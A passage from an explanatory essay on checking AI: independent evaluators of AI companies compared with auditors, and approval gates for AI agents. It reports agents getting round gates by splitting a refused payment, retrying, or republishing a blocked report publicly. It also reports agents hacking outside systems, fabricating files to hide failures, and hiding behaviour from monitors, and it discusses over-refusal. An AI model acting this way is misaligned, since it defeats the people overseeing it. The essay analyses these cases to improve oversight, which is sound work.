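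The companies promised to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording implies that each company will choose and pay its own auditor. The administration hasn't announced a central fund, random assignment or a list of approved firms. Some companies might use a nonprofit that takes no fee, since the original accord allowed for an "evaluator" as well as an auditor.

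The accord's commitments are voluntary and create no new legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as telling the companies to police themselves. Stan points out that it sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and hold its committee meeting a month later, before the auditor had found anything.

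The board committee would have much the same job as a corporate audit committee, so a powerful chief executive could weaken it in the same ways. The accord asks the committee to oversee the auditor's reports and make sure problems are fixed, a somewhat weaker role than if the committee or the auditor had the power to stop a release.

### Short tests and ignored warnings

METR has publicly complained of having too little time to evaluate o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025 (TechCrunch, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). It had less time with them than with an earlier model, o1, and expected that more effort would have produced better performance from the newer models. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

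In a test for dangerous capabilities, a low score makes a model look safer, so an evaluator in a hurry may give a more favourable report than the model deserves, even if nobody asks for one. A short deadline is closer to the overload in Aghion and Tirole's model than to pressure in the sense used here, because it doesn't make an unfavourable finding any worse for the evaluator. The complaint doesn't show why METR had so little time, and a company might set a tight schedule without meaning to influence the result.

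David Robinson made a broader complaint when he left OpenAI in October 2026. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, summarised in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) reports that he told NPR the "culture is broken".

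Robinson also objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. He pointed to an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

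OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It had recently delayed a model release over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). The delay shows that safety concerns can outweigh a launch date, but it doesn't show whether they do so often enough, or whether OpenAI would have waited without the public alarm over the Hugging Face break-in.

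Robinson's resignation and the break-in are documented. His view that the pace leaves too little room for care is one well-placed employee's judgement. His published criticisms are about the company's speed and methods. They don't describe a manager telling him to change a finding, an experience many internal auditors reported in surveys.

A more specific allegation appeared a few days before Robinson left. Basu relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the staff did their job by warning the executives, who overruled or ignored them, as an advisory system allows. But as with the inquiries into banks, a fair test would also count the warnings that executives acted on and those that proved wrong.

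OpenAI also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that the coverage of Robinson's resignation reported no connection to the dismissals. Any company might dismiss staff who leaked its secrets, so the dismissals aren't evidence of retaliation for unwelcome findings. They could still make other safety staff more cautious about raising concerns outside the company.

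### How far evaluators resemble paid auditors

Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company needs access, which the company can withdraw. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

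Access to each AI company is more valuable because there are so few of them. An audit office with 13 clients loses about 8 percent of them when one leaves. An evaluator that works with four AI companies would lose a quarter of its subjects, along with information it couldn't get anywhere else. So the future business *B* in the earlier inequality for an approver can be large even when no fee is involved. METR is better placed than an evaluator with a single client, since it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a company that expelled it would attract unwelcome attention.

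Gyges also objects to personal ties, arguing that many of METR's would disqualify an accountant. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The research on audit committees gives some reason for concern, since auditors reported fewer weaknesses where committee members were friends of the chief executive. But Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and METR has since told the public that Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence. An evaluator subservient to the company would probably not have disclosed that.

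Evaluators of AI companies differ most from auditors in that their approval is not required. A listed American company must have an auditor's opinion on its accounts, but an AI company can release a model after an unfavourable evaluation, or before the evaluator has finished, so it has less to gain from winning the evaluator over. That would change if governments, insurers or large customers required a favourable report. An evaluator's good behaviour today is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if a release depended on its approval.

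Evaluators also lack the standards that auditors work to. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could check. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether a model is well behaved or has just learned to do well on the tests. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports similar doubts about the science, and also doubts about the evaluators' independence.

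In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney, measure the same pollutant and compare the result with the legal limit. But if a second evaluator reaches a different view of an AI model, the first may have made a mistake, or the two may have used different methods. Until evaluators agree on what to measure, a backcheck can't reliably show whether an evaluator went easy on a company or made a reasonable judgement.

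## What the evidence implies for approval gates on AI agents

An approval gate is easier to test and improve than an outside evaluation of a whole AI model, because the approver judges one action at a time, such as a payment or a file deletion, and someone can usually check afterwards whether the decision was right. But most of the evidence on how to run a gate comes from banks, auditors and regulators, and some of it doesn't apply to AI agents because they differ from loan officers.

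### Does the evidence about people carry over?

A proposer has reason to sway the approver instead of improving the proposal when the proposer's reward depends on approval, something besides merit can influence the approver, and influencing the approver is easier than doing better work.

An agent has no salary or career, so findings about bonuses and promotions apply to it only if training has a similar effect. Training can have that effect, since training on approval was enough to produce misleading or manipulative answers in the experiments with hurried evaluators and simulated users. But this happens only if the developer trains the agent on approvals, or on tasks that can't succeed without them. For many agents now in use, only the developer knows whether the reward depends on approval.

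The person who approves an AI agent's actions is probably easier to sway than a credit officer. The approver is often the user, who already wants the task finished, so the agent hardly needs to apply pressure. This is like having the loan officer also sign as credit officer. But users bear the loss if the agent deletes their own files, so they have a reason to be careful that a loan officer paid by volume lacks. That reason is weaker when the agent is handling other people's money or data.

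An agent can also easily make many attempts. Suppose an approver catches a bad request 90 percent of the time and judges each new version independently. A single attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, but the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65 percent. A manager would soon question a loan officer who submitted the same weak application ten times. Easy repetition also helps the overseer, because a tester can have an agent write the same summary 1,000 times with one fact changed, which nobody could ask of a loan officer.

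The biggest difference in AI's favour is that developers can redesign an agent's training. A bank can change a loan officer's bonus, but the officer will still want money. If a developer removes approval from the agent's reward, training stops favouring behaviour that wins approval. The developer would still have to test for habits the agent already has.

The best argument against the comparison is that pressure on human approvers depends on power over them. Gujarat's plants could dismiss their auditors, and Boeing's managers could write bad performance reviews. An agent doesn't hire, pay or promote anyone. The clearest case of an agent pressuring an approver is the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, which failed, and nobody has linked it to a reward for approval. On this view, rewards in AI training have little in common with the rewards in the studies of banks and auditors.

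This is largely right about pressure and, for now, about capture by the agent itself, but it is wrong about shading and bypass, which require no power over the approver. Loan officers at the consumer-loan bank had no power over the formula, and the models in the loan-summary experiment had none over their monitor, yet both got past these checks. Approval fatigue requires no analogy between people and AI agents, because the approvers who get tired are people.

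The objection also leaves out the company that sells the agent. That company designs the approval screen, chooses the default settings and gains when its product runs without interruption, so the evidence about sellers applies to it directly.

### How far the designs have been tested

Mitchell and colleagues propose several of the designs below as remedies for tired overseers. These include *role separation* (the approver doesn't benefit from a yes), planted errors and batch review of actions. They drew on research into automation and human attention but didn't test the remedies.

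| Design | Best evidence | Tested on AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Gate decisions kept out of the reward | MONA and decoupled approval | Only in small, artificial tasks |
| Approver doesn't benefit from a yes | Gujarat's auditors, mortgage credit officers | No |
| Random backchecks with consequences | Gujarat's auditors, as one of four changes | No |
| Planted errors | Anthropic's study of paid testers | As a way to measure approvers, not to improve them |
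| Record of repeated and altered requests | Attempt logs at the consumer-loan bank | A limited version is in use |
| Raw evidence beside the agent's summary | Mortgage credit officers who saw the documents | Only a related test, with an automated approver |
| Fewer and larger decisions | Users reject plans far more often than commands | Fewer prompts alone didn't help in one experiment |
| Automated approver | Anthropic's study of paid testers | Yes |

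### Keeping the gate's answers out of the reward

The most direct remedy is to let the approver's answer determine only whether the action goes ahead. This is hard to do when an agent trains on tasks that include a gate. Suppose the agent earns 1 for a finished task and loses 1 for an unfinished one. A refusal usually leaves the task unfinished, so the reward still depends on approval. The developer could discard every task that ends in a refusal, but an agent about to fail could then avoid the loss by proposing something the approver was sure to refuse. Cursor's agent similarly issued broken commands when the company discarded examples that contained them.

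A separate judgement by people with more time is a better source of reward. Approvers at a gate may have to decide within minutes, but rewards for training can be set later. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the approval for MONA could come from prediction markets, tournaments or entire research projects, as long as it doesn't depend on how the agent's action turned out. They add that the agent could explain its proposal first, though this makes one-step manipulation more likely.

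The developer would lose a lot of free data, have to pay for slow reviewers and, as with MONA, perhaps end up with a less capable agent. Mitchell and colleagues would allow some training on people's preferences if someone audits the approvals against an independent measure of how well people oversee the agent. For example, a developer might use approvals from someone who had caught 18 of 20 planted errors, but not from someone who had caught three.

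### Approvers with nothing to gain from a yes

An approver who doesn't benefit from the action has less reason to overlook its faults. The case for requiring such an approver is stronger when a mistake would harm other people. It would be absurd for someone fixing a personal website to hire a second person to supervise the agent. A company, however, could let engineers approve their own agents' work on a private copy of the code, but require a colleague from another team to approve changes to the live system. If software picked that colleague at random, engineers couldn't choose a lenient one.

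The main drawbacks are that the review takes up the colleague's time and that the colleague may know less about the work. Someone from another team may not know why the agent needs to change a particular setting and may have to take the engineer's word for it, as the Swiss credit officers often did with their loan officers.

Output targets can undo the benefit of separation. Anthropic reports that at businesses that adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25 percent more code changes. An employer that judged its reviewers by the number of changes shipped would reward them for approving more, as volume pay does.

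### Backchecks and planted errors

For an agent, a backcheck means a second reviewer, with more time and no stake in the answer, re-examines a random sample of decisions. Random sampling works well for common faults and badly for rare ones. If 10 of 10,000 approved actions were dangerous, a random sample of 5 percent would contain an average of 0.5 dangerous actions. A company therefore needs to check a larger share of the actions that could do the most harm.

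Planted errors reveal more about the approver. If an approver catches 80 of 100 harmless planted errors, their true catch rate is probably within about eight percentage points of 80 percent. Anthropic's tester study showed that such tests are practical, but not that regular testing keeps people alert. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could also use to judge performance, and that people may change how they work just to score well. For example, approvers might learn to recognise the planted errors.

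When a backcheck finds that an agent has misled its approver, penalising the agent in training is risky, because models have learned to hide behaviour that a monitor penalises. It is safer to require approval for more of the agent's actions until the developer finds the cause.

### Repeated requests and raw evidence

The consumer-loan bank hid failed attempts from almost everyone, but the software that runs an agent can easily record every attempt and show it to the approver. The software should group requests by their effect instead of their wording, because an agent can often get the same result another way. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. An approver who saw only the second request might not have realised that the report was meant to stay inside the company.

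Auto mode already counts the actions it blocks, and after three in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user. This limits the agent's retries, but it also passes the decision to a person, and people did far worse than the program in the tester study. A user who knew about the blocks might check more carefully than those testers did, but the study doesn't show whether they would. Ending the session instead would be safer, but it would annoy users more.

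A corrected request also looks like a repeated attempt, so a gate that automatically rejected second requests would reject corrections too. A better gate would show the approver what has changed since the first request.

The approver also needs evidence not written by the agent. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures from users by fabricating files or substituting other sources for unavailable ones. They recommend checking an agent's summaries against the raw record of its actions. Auto mode's model judged actions better when it didn't see the agent's explanations and tool output.

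A complete log can leave the approver uninformed, since few people will read 400 lines to approve one command. The approval screen should instead show the few facts on which the decision depends. A program other than the agent should fetch them, because an agent that chooses the evidence can still slant it.

### Fewer decisions and automated approvers

Reviewing related actions in a batch reduces fatigue and lets the approver see what they add up to. But it also makes one bad action easier to hide among 30 good ones, so irreversible actions need separate approval. Larger batches also weaken MONA if the developer treats each batch as a single training step.

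An automated approver doesn't get tired. Auto mode also ignores permission rules that users had written so broadly that an agent could run any code without approval. Whatever the user has said, it never knowingly approves certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so an agent has nothing to gain by arguing for them.

The AI testing organisation Apollo Research attacked auto mode with invented malicious actions, and Anthropic strengthened the program in response. The program's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. On a set Anthropic had never seen, it caught about half the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had caught. The unseen set worked like a backcheck, because Anthropic couldn't prepare the program for it.

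A single weakness in an automated approver exposes every customer who uses it, and a model trained against the approver may find that weakness. A company that makes both the agent and the approver, as Anthropic does, also has a conflict of interest. This resembles a plant choosing its own auditor, even if the company has good reasons to make the approver strict. Customers could reduce the conflict by choosing an approver from another supplier or by testing the approver with deliberate errors of their own.

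An automated approver can also refuse too much. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions include at least one refusal by auto mode. Anthropic calls this evidence that the program is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure alone can't establish that, because it doesn't separate dangerous actions from harmless ones blocked by mistake. Excessive caution also reduces safety, since annoyed users turn the gate off. Gusto had adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping permission checks altogether.

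### Article 14 and Microsoft's draft code

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay aware that they may rely too much on the system, interpret its outputs, intervene, and override or reverse what it does.

The duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards weren't ready, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. An agent that only edits code or pays invoices would probably fall outside both groups.

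The abilities in that summary are necessary for a working gate, but they aren't enough. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically use these abilities at each decision. The list also leaves out what the overseer gains from a yes. A lender could give its overseer all these abilities and still pay that person for each loan approved. The technical standards could cover some of what is missing, but by October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared.

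Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own AI models, published in September 2026, sets rules for the proposer rather than the approver. The models must never resist correction or shutdown, and any violation of the code counts as a failure (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). An agent that works around a restriction to finish its task has therefore failed, and should have left the task undone. Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on the draft and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year, for use in developing models from 2027 (Tilo, *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*, 2026).

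The rule targets agents that treat a refusal as an obstacle, but its effect will depend on how Microsoft turns it into reward. Suppose a finished task earns 1, an honest failure earns 0, and the developer detects 90 percent of workarounds. If a detected workaround also earns 0, workarounds still earn 0.1 on average, more than honest failure. Honest failure becomes the better choice only if the developer deducts more than 0.11 for each detected workaround, and that penalty could teach the agent to hide its workarounds. Microsoft says the code doesn't replace other safeguards, such as monitoring.

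### A gate for an agent that makes payments

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, who send about 1,000 invoices a month. The agent may pay an invoice of up to €2,000 without approval if the supplier's bank details haven't changed and the payment is for an existing order. The payment system checks these facts against records that the agent can't edit. About 900 invoices qualify. The other 100 go to an approver in the finance department, who doesn't work for the people ordering the goods and has no target for the number of invoices to clear.

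The agent asks to pay €18,400 for 25 laptops. The payment system fetches the invoice, the order and the delivery record from the files and shows them to the approver first. The approver enters a provisional answer before seeing the agent's summary. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this step because people tend to agree with a recommendation they have already seen. The summary describes the order as complete, but the delivery record lists only 20 laptops, so the approver refuses to pay until the other five arrive.

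The agent has instructions to clear all open invoices, so it splits the bill into ten payments of €1,840, each small enough to need no approval. But the payment system adds up all requests for the same invoice, so it holds the ten payments and shows them to the approver as a second attempt at the refused payment. Under a rule like Microsoft's, splitting the bill would count as a failure even if the payments had gone through. The agent should have left the invoice unpaid and noted that five laptops were missing.

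At the end of the month, an internal auditor from outside the finance department rechecks a random 45 of the 900 automatic payments, 9 of the 90 that the approver allowed, and all 10 refusals. At 15 minutes each, the 64 checks take 16 hours. The approver spends about 17 hours on the 100 requests, at ten minutes each, and would spend 167 hours if every invoice needed approval. The auditor also plants five false requests during the month, and the payment system blocks any that the approver allows.

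An approver who misses several planted requests gets a lighter queue or more training. If the agent's summaries repeatedly contradict the records, the company lowers the limit for automatic payments from €2,000 to €500 and reports the problem to the developer. The company doesn't let the developer use the approver's answers as reward.

The auditor checks the refusals because an approver who is blamed for bad payments, and gets no credit for good ones, is safest refusing anything doubtful. Suppose paying a bad €5,000 invoice loses the whole amount, while refusing a good one costs €200 in late fees and lost goodwill. The company should refuse only if the chance that the invoice is bad exceeds about 4 percent (200 ÷ 5,200). An approver who answers only for bad payments might refuse at 1 percent.

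An approver can therefore be wrong in most refusals without being too strict. If seven of ten refused invoices were sound, the refusals cost the company €1,400 and saved it €15,000. But if the auditor found that the last 100 refused invoices were all sound, the refusals would have cost the company €20,000 and saved it nothing, and its purchasing managers would probably have started paying suppliers by credit card to avoid the gate.
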